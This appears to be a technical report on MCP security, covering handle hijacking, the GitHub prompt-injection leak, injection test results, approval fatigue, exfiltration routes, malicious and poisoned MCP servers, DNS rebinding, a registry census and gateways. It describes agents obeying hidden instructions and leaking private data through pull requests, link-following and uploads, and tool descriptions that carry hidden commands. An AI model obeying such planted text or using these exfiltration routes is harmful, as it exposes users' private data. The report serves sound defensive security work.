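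OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) describes a worse version of the mistake in the same library's experimental support for long-running tasks. On servers with this feature enabled, any client could list everyone's tasks, read their results and cancel them. Long random task IDs gave no protection, because the server gave them to any client that asked. A client could also collect questions meant for another user, which the server then deleted, so that user never saw them.

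### Why handles bring the problem back

In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions from MCP, Peter Alexander (2026) argues that clients never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open for as long as they ran. A shopping cart tied to a session could therefore disappear between two calls or turn up in an unrelated conversation.

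In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90 percent did not use the session ID, 2.5 percent stored application data under it and 0.5 percent tied login data to it.

Handles have replaced sessions in MCP. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to compare two contracts. The document server's `start_comparison` tool returns the handle `cmp_a81f` (shortened here), which the model passes to `add_file` and `get_result`. If the server looks up the comparison by the handle alone, another user, Ben, can read it by sending Ana's handle with his own token. MCP's term for this is state handle hijacking.

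Handles leak more easily than session IDs because they are part of the conversation, whereas session IDs travelled in a header that the model didn't need to see. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, in the prompts that agents write for other agents and in text that people copy and paste. Each server's author is also now responsible for the check, because they write the code that looks up handles. With sessions, one release of the Python library could fix the lookup for every server that upgraded.

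Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends random handles that expire, and storing each piece of state under the user and the handle together:

| Request | Where the server looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's token with `cmp_a81f` | `ana-4821:cmp_a81f` | Her comparison |
| Ben's token with `cmp_a81f` | `ben-7310:cmp_a81f` | Nothing |

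The server must take the user ID from the verified token. If the ID came from a tool argument, one user could supply another's. A server that accepts tokens from several authorization servers should also use the token's issuer to identify the user, since two authorization servers could give different people the same ID.

This design is better than a separate ownership check because a developer who forgets the check leaves the state open, whereas here Ben's lookup finds no entry. But it also stops users from sharing work by passing a handle to a colleague, which Alexander counts as an advantage of handles. Ana's own sub-agents can still use the handle if they carry her token. For her to share it with Ben, the server would need a list of permitted users. Alexander compares this to Google Docs, where a document's address identifies it and a list controls who can open it.

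A server without logins has no user to check, so whoever has the handle has access. Alexander recommends giving handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. This makes guessing impractical but doesn't help if the handle leaks.

### An issue that leaked private repositories

Keying state to the user doesn't help when the wrong request comes from Ana's own agent, as it can after a prompt injection. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone can report a problem with a public one by opening an issue. For the test, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers set up an account with one public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones.

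1. The attacker opened an issue on the game's public page. The text, which Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes, complained that the author deserved more recognition and asked the reader to go through the README files in all the author's repositories.
2. The owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent called the GitHub server, and the attacker's text reached the model along with the other issues.
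4. The model followed the text and read the private repositories.
5. It opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public page. The request contained the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.
6. Anyone, including the attacker, could now read it.

Every call used the owner's credentials for something the owner was allowed to do. The agent was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because it followed the attacker's instructions using the owner's authority. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no bug and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server. Claude Desktop asked for approval of each call by default, but many users had already chosen "Always Allow".

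The attacker needed no account on the owner's systems and no stolen token, only a place to leave text that the agent would read.

### How often newer models comply

Models have become much harder to trick since then, although the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents that used a browser through MCP tools. They counted an attack as successful if it would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

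| Models | Permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models | No additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, a similar setting in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly after the test.

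After zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and if runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 3 ÷ 72, or 4 percent. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised those against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker can keep adjusting the text until it works on the current one.

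The security researcher Johann Rehberger published such an attack on 26 August. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, it began with a request to summarise a web page. The agent then made a series of small decisions by itself, such as switching to a command-line program when its usual web tool didn't work. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. A variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

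Rehberger cautions that these samples are small. The results also don't contradict the commissioned test, which measured how Opus 5 handles a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger was looking for one that works. Ana's company should expect most hidden instructions to fail, but it can't rely on that against someone who has studied its assistant.

### Asking the user to confirm

Many applications ask the user to approve risky tool calls. This leaves the decision to the only person who knows what she wanted, but people approve almost every request. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool accept 97 percent of permission prompts.

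Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

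The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Its data from real use points in the same direction, but the company compared only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

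Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the dialogs in Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed every parameter of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. An attacker can hide stolen data in the part that is off the screen.

Confirmation may work better when it is rare and about something the user understands. The same users who accepted nearly every permission prompt rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, although some of those rejections were surely about quality, not safety. Ana's assistant could read files without prompting and ask only before something leaves her account, showing her the recipient and the full text. She could judge "Send these four pages to an address you have never written to" more easily than a tool name with a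 list of arguments.

### Separating reading from sending

The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination behind the GitHub leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. This fits Ana's assistant, which needs her contracts and has to read what suppliers write, but rarely needs to send anything.

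OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison likes that the limits are fixed rules and don't depend on an AI system to judge each request, since an attacker could fool that system too.

Finding every route by which data can leak is difficult. Anthropic had restricted one of Claude's web tools to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't have the model put private data into a new address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to find the user's profile by following the letters one at a time. The order of the requests in the site's log revealed the user's name,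 home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

A list of approved destinations can also fail if anyone can have an account at one of them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. The security firm Prompt Armor hid instructions that told the agent to upload the user's files to Anthropic's domain with an attacker's account key, which let the attacker download them.

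Data can also leave Ana's document server in less obvious ways. Anyone who can change a file's permissions can share it with an outsider. The tool that imports files from the web can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain a sentence from a contract.

A separation rule has to run where the whole conversation is visible, which is normally the host. An MCP server receives only the calls made to it, so it can't detect that the model has just read a supplier's text through another server. Invariant Labs offers such a rule in its product that checks calls between agents and MCP servers. The rule limits an agent to one repository per session by refusing any call that names a different one. This would have stopped the GitHub attack at step 4. It would also stop an owner from copying code between two projects, and it does nothing when the secret and the attacker's text are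 in the same repository.

Once Ana's assistant has read a document from outside the company, the host could block every tool it lists as able to send data out, until she starts a new conversation. This would restrict her less than the rule David C cites, under which the assistant would lose access to her other files. The assistant could still compare the supplier's contract with last year's, but Ana would have to send the comparison herself.

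### Where OAuth helps

OAuth lets a server keep one user's files from another, because each token identifies a user and the server can check that user on every call. OAuth can do little against prompt injection beyond limiting the damage.

Different tokens would have changed the outcome in the GitHub case:

| What the token allows | Read the issues | Read the private repositories | Open the public pull request |
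|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing in every repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading in every repository | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading and writing in the public repository | Yes | No | Yes, but with nothing private to reveal |

The last token is the safest for reviewing issues, and Invariant Labs advises limiting agents to the repositories they need. It also warns that fixed token permissions can make an agent less useful, because an owner who works across several projects in one conversation needs a broader token.

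The read-only token blocks the pull request, but the model would still have the private data in its context. It could send that data through any other server connected to the same assistant, such as a mail server, because GitHub's token doesn't restrict what those servers accept.

Step-up authorization could also interrupt the attack. If the agent had only a read-only token, its attempt to open a pull request would bring up a consent page. But that page would show the permission the agent needs, not the text it is about to publish. An owner who thinks the agent needs the permission to deal with the issues may well approve it, and the client would then keep it for later calls, including any triggered by the next malicious issue.

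## Third-party servers as a supply-chain risk

Narrow tokens limit what a supplier's hidden text can do through a legitimate server. They help less against a malicious one, because Ana has to give any document server enough access to read her documents. Security specialists call a malicious server a supply-chain risk because the attacker gets in through a component the victim chose to install.

### What installing a server gives away

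A document server on Ana's laptop runs under her user account, so it can also read her browser's saved data and the configuration file where the assistant may keep the keys for her other MCP servers. OAuth scopes don't limit this, because a program doesn't need a token to open a local file.

A remote server can't open files on Ana's laptop, but it holds her storage token and has access to every request and document that passes through it. She can't inspect the machine it runs on. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by a researcher at the security company OX Security, points out that a remote server can run entirely different code from what is in its public repository.

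| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Everything Ana's account can reach | Whatever her storage token allows, and whatever the assistant sends |
| What limits it | A sandbox, if she uses one | The token's scopes and the storage provider's own checks |
| What she can inspect | The installed code | Only the replies |
| How she cuts it off | Remove it, then replace every key it could have read | Withdraw her consent at the storage provider |

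A later draft of the Model Context Protocol security guidance lists three ways to attack through a local server. An attacker can put a hostile start-up command in the client's configuration, hide malicious code in the server itself, or use a web page to reach a server that is already running.

### Malicious packages

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was a copy of a genuine one. Postmark, an email delivery service, had published its MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it was not involved and had never published its server on npm.

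According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. An approval prompt would have shown the user the recipient and text that the model supplied, but not the extra copy, which the server added afterwards.

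Koi estimates that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumes that 20 percent of the 1,500 weekly downloads represent active users, that each of the resulting 300 organisations sends 10 to 50 emails a day, and that all the active users had moved to the new version. Only the download figure is measured. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record, appeared nine days after the release. The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines continued to forward mail.

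Users could have avoided postmark-mcp by checking who published it, but that check fails when an attacker infects a genuine company's package. In November 2025, OSV (2025) listed as malicious three versions of the MCP server from Postman, an unrelated company that makes API testing tools. The record links these versions to Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect the packages they maintain.

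Attackers can also avoid package registries altogether. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported on 3 December that two servers on GitHub posed as tools for traders on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. The security company Apiiro, which calls the operation MIOU, tested the attack on an isolated Windows machine:

1. The user copies the repository from GitHub and configures an agent such as Claude or Cursor to use it.
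2. The agent starts the server, which installs the packages it needs.
3. About 18 seconds after the start, the server downloads an encrypted program and loads it into memory. The agent hasn't called any tool yet.
4. The malware steals data and watches the clipboard. When the user copies a crypto address, it substitutes one of the attackers' own.

Asking Ana to approve each tool call would come too late to stop this. Apiiro found that the 23 substitute addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, but these receipts are not confirmed losses.

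The attackers also faked the signs that developers use to judge a project. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run.

### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

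A hostile server can also manipulate the model through its tool descriptions. When Ana's assistant connects to a server, the host gives the model a description of each tool to help it choose among them. The description of a currency converter could include an instruction to read a particular file first and put its contents in the request. Ana might see only a tool called "convert", while the model reads the whole description and may treat the instruction as part of how the tool works.

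Researchers call this form of prompt injection tool poisoning. The model receives the tool's description from the start, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a particular issue or contract. The instruction can also concern other servers' tools, so the model may follow it without calling the converter. In a related attack, the rug pull, a server works as expected until users trust it and then becomes malicious.

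The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a February case in which the security company Socket found at least 19 malicious npm packages, some with names that resemble popular tools, such as `claud-code`. The malware waited two to four days, then added its own MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor and other coding assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each containing hidden instructions for the assistant to read the user's login keys, Amazon credentials and password files and collect them in a folder for the malware to send out later.

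The malware was already running on the victim's computer and could have read those files itself. Using the assistant probably makes the theft look like normal activity by a trusted program. A remote server gains more from tool poisoning, because the model can fetch files that the server can't reach.

*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) attributes much of the weakness to hosts. It found that they don't verify the model's output before turning it into tool calls, which lets a hostile server steer the model into leaking data.

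### Web pages that reach local servers

Some local servers use HTTP instead of stdio, so any program that can connect to their port can send them requests. Browsers normally prevent a web page from reading another site's replies, but an attacker can use DNS rebinding to get around this. Suppose Ana runs the document server at `127.0.0.1:8000` without a login:

1. She opens a malicious page at `attacker.example:8000`.
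2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page's script sends another request to `attacker.example:8000`. The browser still treats this as the same site, but the request now goes to the document server.
4. The script calls the server's tools and reads the replies.

The server can detect this because the request's host is still `attacker.example`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), MCP's official Python library had such protection but left it off by default. The flaw, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, affected servers that ran on the user's own machine over HTTP without authentication. Since version 1.23.0, the library's FastMCP component has turned the protection on automatically for servers at 127.0.0.1 or `localhost`. Developers who use lower-level components still have to configure it themselves.

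Servers that use the stdio transport aren't exposed to this attack, and the later security draft recommends stdio for local servers. If a local server must use HTTP, the draft recommends requiring a token or using a restricted channel between programs on the same machine.

Some local servers also accept connections from other machines. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a June 2025 study of 7,000 servers by Backslash Security, which found hundreds that anyone on the same local network could reach. If a laptop running one of these servers joined a café's wireless network, strangers on that network could connect to the server.

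### The dispute over start-up commands

In April 2026, OX Security argued that the way MCP's official libraries start local servers was itself a vulnerability. A client gives the library a command and its arguments, and the library runs them:

```
StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["document_server.py"]
)
```

If the program turns out not to be an MCP server, the library returns an error, but the command has already run. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security reports running commands on six live platforms that let outsiders choose the command. One was Letta AI, a service for building agents. Its web page offered only remote MCP connections, but its server also accepted local ones.

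OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a systemic vulnerability that every developer using the libraries inherits. It lists flaws in ten products, three of which had patches when OX published. OX asked Anthropic to make the libraries run only commands the developer had approved in advance, or at least to require a setting that marks arbitrary commands as dangerous.

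Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes its reply that this was not a valid vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否* (三木, 2026) reports that Anthropic also called the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers could not all be expected to find and fix the problem themselves.

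Anthropic's argument holds for Ana's laptop. A local server is a program, so her assistant has to run a command to start it, and the library can't check whether the program is an MCP server without running it. If she chose and approved the command, the library has done what she wanted.

The argument doesn't work for a hosted platform, where a stranger supplies the command and it runs on the operator's machine without anyone asking the operator for permission. It also fails when the user doesn't see the change. OX found that the agent in Windsurf, a code editor, could edit its own list of MCP servers. A hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent add an entry, and Windsurf ran the new command without asking the user.

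These are errors in the applications, much like passing untrusted input to any other function that runs commands. OX's download count doesn't measure how many applications make this error, and its figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper limit.

OX's own research also exposed a weakness in its preferred fix. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already restricted which programs could run, but one of the permitted programs could launch others. An effective list of permitted programs would also have to specify the exact arguments for each one. That suits a hosted platform with a few known servers, but not a desktop assistant whose users add servers unknown to its makers.

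A setting with a name like `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which OX also suggested, seems a reasonable compromise. It wouldn't stop careless developers, but it would warn them as they made the mistake. Several unrelated teams have made this mistake, as several did with SSRF, which suggests that the libraries could do more to discourage it, as OX argues. However, the term "systemic vulnerability" wrongly implies that every program using the libraries is open to attack.

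### A census of the official registry

Individual cases don't show how common dangerous servers are. Anyone can publish a server in MCP's official registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 of its server entries in August 2026. Of these, 17,190 named a usable GitHub repository, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353, about two-thirds of the registry. Most of the other 2,837 pointed to repositories that no longer existed.

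A scanner then searched the code for 31 text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. To detect token passthrough, for example, it looked for code that takes a token from the caller and puts it in the header of an outgoing request. It flagged 2,183 servers.

Text patterns often produce false alarms, so Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand for each of the seven weaknesses that the scanner had found. Of the 294 findings, 165 (56 percent) were real. Kraishan used the results to correct each rate:

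corrected rate = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × share of checked findings that were real

For unauthenticated exposure, this gives 1,373 ÷ 14,353 × 30 ÷ 42, or 6.83 percent.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Observed rate | Real findings in the sample | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
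| Fetching unchecked addresses (SSRF) | 191 | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority (overly broad scopes) | 127 | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 98 | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | – | – |

Kraishan classed four of the weaknesses as high severity: exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning. The scanner found at least one of these in 11.14 percent of servers, or about 7.6 percent after the correction.

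Exposure accounts for most of that, meaning the code accepts connections from any network, allows requests from any website or turns authentication off. Kraishan blames the templates and frameworks that developers start from, and recommends that these accept only local connections by default. The rate is far lower than the share of open servers that Zhou and colleagues found, but they tested live remote servers, while Kraishan looked for settings in code.

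High-severity findings were also more common in servers that declared the older SSE transport (44.2 percent) than in those using Streamable HTTP (12.3 percent).

#### What the scanner may have missed

Kraishan describes the corrected rates as lower bounds because they exclude false alarms but don't add missed cases. The true rate of token passthrough could be much higher. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found passthrough in two. If those files were typical of the 248,817 collected, the scanner would have missed passthrough in about 4,000 files, compared with the 98 servers it flagged. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they cast doubt on the 0.54 percent figure.

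The census may also have missed some tool poisoning. Kraishan calculates from zero cases in 14,353 servers that the true rate of obvious poisoning is probably below 0.03 percent. But the scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, which it recovered from only 4,238 repositories. Dividing three by that number gives an upper limit of about 0.07 percent. That limit is still low, but it doesn't cover disguised instructions, which Kraishan says the scanner would miss. The census could not detect the February malware's server either, because it was added directly to victims' settings without passing through the registry.

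Other limits apply to the whole table. One person labelled all the findings, so nobody could measure how often a second reader would disagree. A matching pattern doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the code, and Kraishan didn't run any of the servers. The results may not apply to other marketplaces or to the third of the registry whose code was unavailable.

#### Servers that changed under the same name

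Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About half (51.1 percent) had changed their description, packages or remote addresses. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

Most silent changes were probably harmless. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake, and 3,242 of the roughly 3,600 servers in this group had rewritten their descriptions.

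More seriously, 370 servers (4.2 percent) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify existing clients of the change. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a server could add hidden instructions to a tool without changing its registry entry.

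Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This is only a correlation, and Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the changes and the findings. Server size may also contribute, because servers with more code had more findings and the comparison didn't adjust for size.

Popularity was a poor guide to safety, since the number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. After adjusting for size and age, servers with more stars had fewer serious weaknesses, but stars, age, licence and the other visible signs together explained little of the variation between servers. MIOU's popularity appears to have been bought, which is another reason not to rely on stars.

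### Abandoned domains and "always allow"

OX Security published a second study in September 2026, on where public MCP servers run. It collected 15,465 entries and reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames. The Hacker News says the entries came from five registries, whereas Muncaster names three.

The hostnames led to machines outside the United States in 15.6 percent of cases, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it isn't a security flaw. Another 0.45 percent used services that make a personal computer reachable from the internet, so those servers probably ran in people's homes.

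The 2.3 percent of hostnames that no longer worked are more worrying. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year. Suppose the document server's operator goes out of business and an attacker buys the domain. Ana's assistant still has the address, so it sends the attacker its next request and her access token. That token is of little use elsewhere if the operator followed the audience rules, but a static storage key would work immediately. In either case, the attacker writes the tool descriptions that her model reads and can send her to a fake login page.

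OX also tested the "always allow" option in Claude Code. A hostile server asked for a harmless file, and the user approved the request permanently. The server then asked for a sensitive file, such as `.env`, which often contains passwords, and got it without another approval prompt. Anthropic replied that this was documented behaviour and that the model's ability to notice malicious content was a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

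The test used Claude Haiku 3.5, which was already an old, small model. Tests that Anthropic commissioned suggest newer Claude models are much less likely to follow a malicious request, but the permission would still let the call through if one did. "Always allow" therefore leaves the model's refusal as the last safeguard. This matters most with a remote server, because a local one could have read the `.env` file directly.

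### What each defence misses

None of the usual defences would have stopped every attack described above:

| Defence | What it helps against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the exact command | A hostile start-up command, as in Windsurf | A malicious package with an ordinary command |
| Sandbox | MIOU's installation of a clipboard hijacker | postmark-mcp, which misused the access it needed |
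| Pinned version | postmark-mcp, for users who had pinned an earlier version | A server that was hostile from its first release |
| Pinned host | A silent move to another host | New code on the same host, or a new owner of the domain |
| Renewed consent after a change | New instructions in a tool description | New behaviour under the same description |
| Registry checks | Packages that are already known to be malicious | Code copied from GitHub, and whatever a remote server really runs |

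#### Showing the command

The later security draft requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the complete command, warn that it will run code on the user's machine and wait for approval. Ana would notice a command that deletes files, but `npx docs-mcp` looks the same whether or not the package is malicious.

The command can also change without an installation dialog. The February malware edited the assistants' settings files directly. In July 2026, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which closed a common route for malware. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that within a month the worm was instead using the configuration files of code editors and AI agents to run when a developer opened a project. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) counted more than 440 infected npm packages in that wave. A client should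 therefore ask for approval again whenever the command in its settings differs from the one the user approved.

#### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, regardless of what its code does. The draft recommends starting local servers with few privileges and letting the user grant access to particular folders or the network. Ana's document server might be allowed to read one folder and contact only the storage provider. A program hidden inside it then couldn't read her login keys or install itself elsewhere on the laptop.

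A sandbox doesn't stop a server from misusing the access it still has. The hostile version of postmark-mcp sent its copies of emails through Postmark's service, which any sandbox for that server would have to allow. A general coding server is also hard to confine, because it may need access to most of the developer's files and the ability to run programs.

#### Pinning and renewed consent

Pinning means telling the client to use one particular version, such as `docs-mcp@2.3.1`, instead of the newest. This gives other people time to discover a bad release before the client runs it. The server's own dependencies need fixed versions too, or a new release of one of them can bring in malicious code. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so someone who had pinned the MCP Python library to a version before 1.23.0 would still be exposed to DNS rebinding.

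For remote servers, Kraishan suggests that clients record the host at first use and warn the user if it changes. A client could do the same for tools by storing a fingerprint of each one:

fingerprint = SHA-256(name + description + input format)

If the fingerprint changed, the assistant would show Ana the old and new text and ask her to approve the tool again. This check wouldn't reveal a change in the server's code, and postmark-mcp didn't need to alter a description to copy people's mail.

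If Ana were asked too often, she would get used to saying yes. In Kraishan's data, the median gap between changed versions was one day, so asking about every change would be impractical. Host changes were much rarer, with 441 among the 8,900 servers in eleven months. Asking only about new hosts, new tools and changed tool descriptions would probably keep the number of questions manageable.

#### Registry checks

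Most registries do little checking of the servers submitted to them. In its April research, OX Security submitted a test server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. GitHub's managed registry blocked it, according to the company's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*.

Some package registries also publish provenance, a signed record of which project and build process produced a package. That record would have exposed postmark-mcp as somebody else's work. But The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes how, in May, attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a set of popular web development libraries. They published 84 malicious versions with valid provenance, because the project's own system had built them.

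Automated scans can search for malicious or careless code, but people still have to review the results. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI-assisted search of 19,000 MCP servers. The first pass reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers had a different model check a random sample of 2,287 of these. It confirmed only 438, which they reviewed by hand.

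Kraishan recommends that the registry store each version's tool definitions and publish the differences, so that clients can warn users about them. The registry could also require new consent when a server moves to another host. For a remote server, the published differences would show when the advertised tools had changed, but only the operator would still be able to see the code behind them.

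## Controls that cover many servers at once

Ana can check one server before she installs it, but her company may run dozens. Before Kumar and colleagues built their gateway, each team at their organisation chose its own authentication. Some teams used none because their servers were "internal only", others shared one static key among all callers, and a few used full OAuth. When an employee left, someone had to contact every server team. Finding out who had called a tool on a given day meant matching logs from a dozen systems.

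The July 2026 revision doesn't solve this. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that all of the revision's authorization changes protect the exchange between one client and one authorization server. Companies therefore move some decisions out of individual servers, either to a gateway that tool calls pass through or to the login system employees already use.

### One tool call through a gateway

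With a gateway, Ana's assistant needs only one address, `https://mcp.example.com`, for all the company's MCP servers. Suppose she asks it to read the supplier contract:

1. The assistant sends the tool call to the gateway with its credential. The gateway verifies the credential and finds Ana's user ID and the client she is using.
2. The gateway asks a policy service whether this user may call this tool, through this client, with these arguments.
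3. If the answer is yes, the gateway gets a token for the document server, by token exchange or from an encrypted store.
4. The gateway calls the document server, which checks the token and confirms that Ana may open the file.
5. The gateway logs the call and returns the contract.

The rule for step 2 might be:

```
allow if
    user is in group "legal"
    and client is on the approved list
    and tool = "read_document"
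    and path starts with "/contracts/"
```

Under the current protocol, requests carry the method and tool name in headers, so a gateway can apply tool rules without reading the message body. The guide *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* recommends refusing everything by default, then allowing particular methods and groups of tools, with stricter rules for tools that write. The gateway must also check that the headers match the body, because a caller could put `read_document` in the header and `delete_document` in the body.

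Rules about arguments are harder to write. The path `/contracts/../payroll/ben.pdf` passes the rule above but leads to the payroll folder. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that a check should examine the resource the call would actually reach, which often only the document server can work out. Kumar and colleagues keep such rules out of their gateway. The gateway checks whether a person may reach a tool, and the system that holds the data controls which records that person may see.

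*Bounded Agents* (2026) also treats the gateway as an addition to the server's own checks. Its gateway narrows an agent's authority each time the agent delegates work and refuses any action it can't log. This keeps the log complete, but if the log storage fails, every tool behind the gateway stops.

A gateway can add little delay. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) measured one written in about 5,600 lines of Python. Evaluating the policy took 36 microseconds, and the median time to return a call that needed a person's approval was 3.5 milliseconds. Neither figure includes network delay or the time the person takes to decide.

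#### Approval lists and logs

The gateway forwards calls only to servers on its approval list. That list is also a good place to record each server's host and a fingerprint of its tool descriptions. If either changes, an administrator can review the change once, so that each employee doesn't have to judge it.

Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that shows each agent only some of the tools. The gateway also checks permission when an agent calls a tool, so it refuses a call to a hidden tool even if an attacker has told the agent the tool's name.

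The log entry for Ana's call might be:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:00:03Z",
  "user": "ana-4821",
  "client": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "server": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
  "tool": "read_document",
  "arguments": { "path": "/contracts/supplier.pdf" },
  "decision": "allow"
}
```

During a security review, Kumar's team was asked what every agent had done for every user in the previous month, and answered with one query. But a detailed log also contains private data. Tuskira's demonstration setup stores the full text of requests to language models and the responses, up to 1 MiB each, unless the operator turns this off.

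### People and automated callers

A gateway also has to serve programs that run without a user. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an MCP server for Office 365. An employee who asks for a summary of unread mail should reach only their own mailbox. A nightly program that compiles the team's calendar has no user and must not be able to obtain any user's token. Both requests go to the same address, and the gateway tells them apart by their credentials.

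| Caller | Identity that the third-party API sees | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, through her assistant | Ana | Whether her role allows the tool |
| A nightly program | The program's service account | Whether that account may use the tool; it refuses access as any user |
| Ana, using a tool that runs under a service account | The service account | Whether Ana may act through that account |

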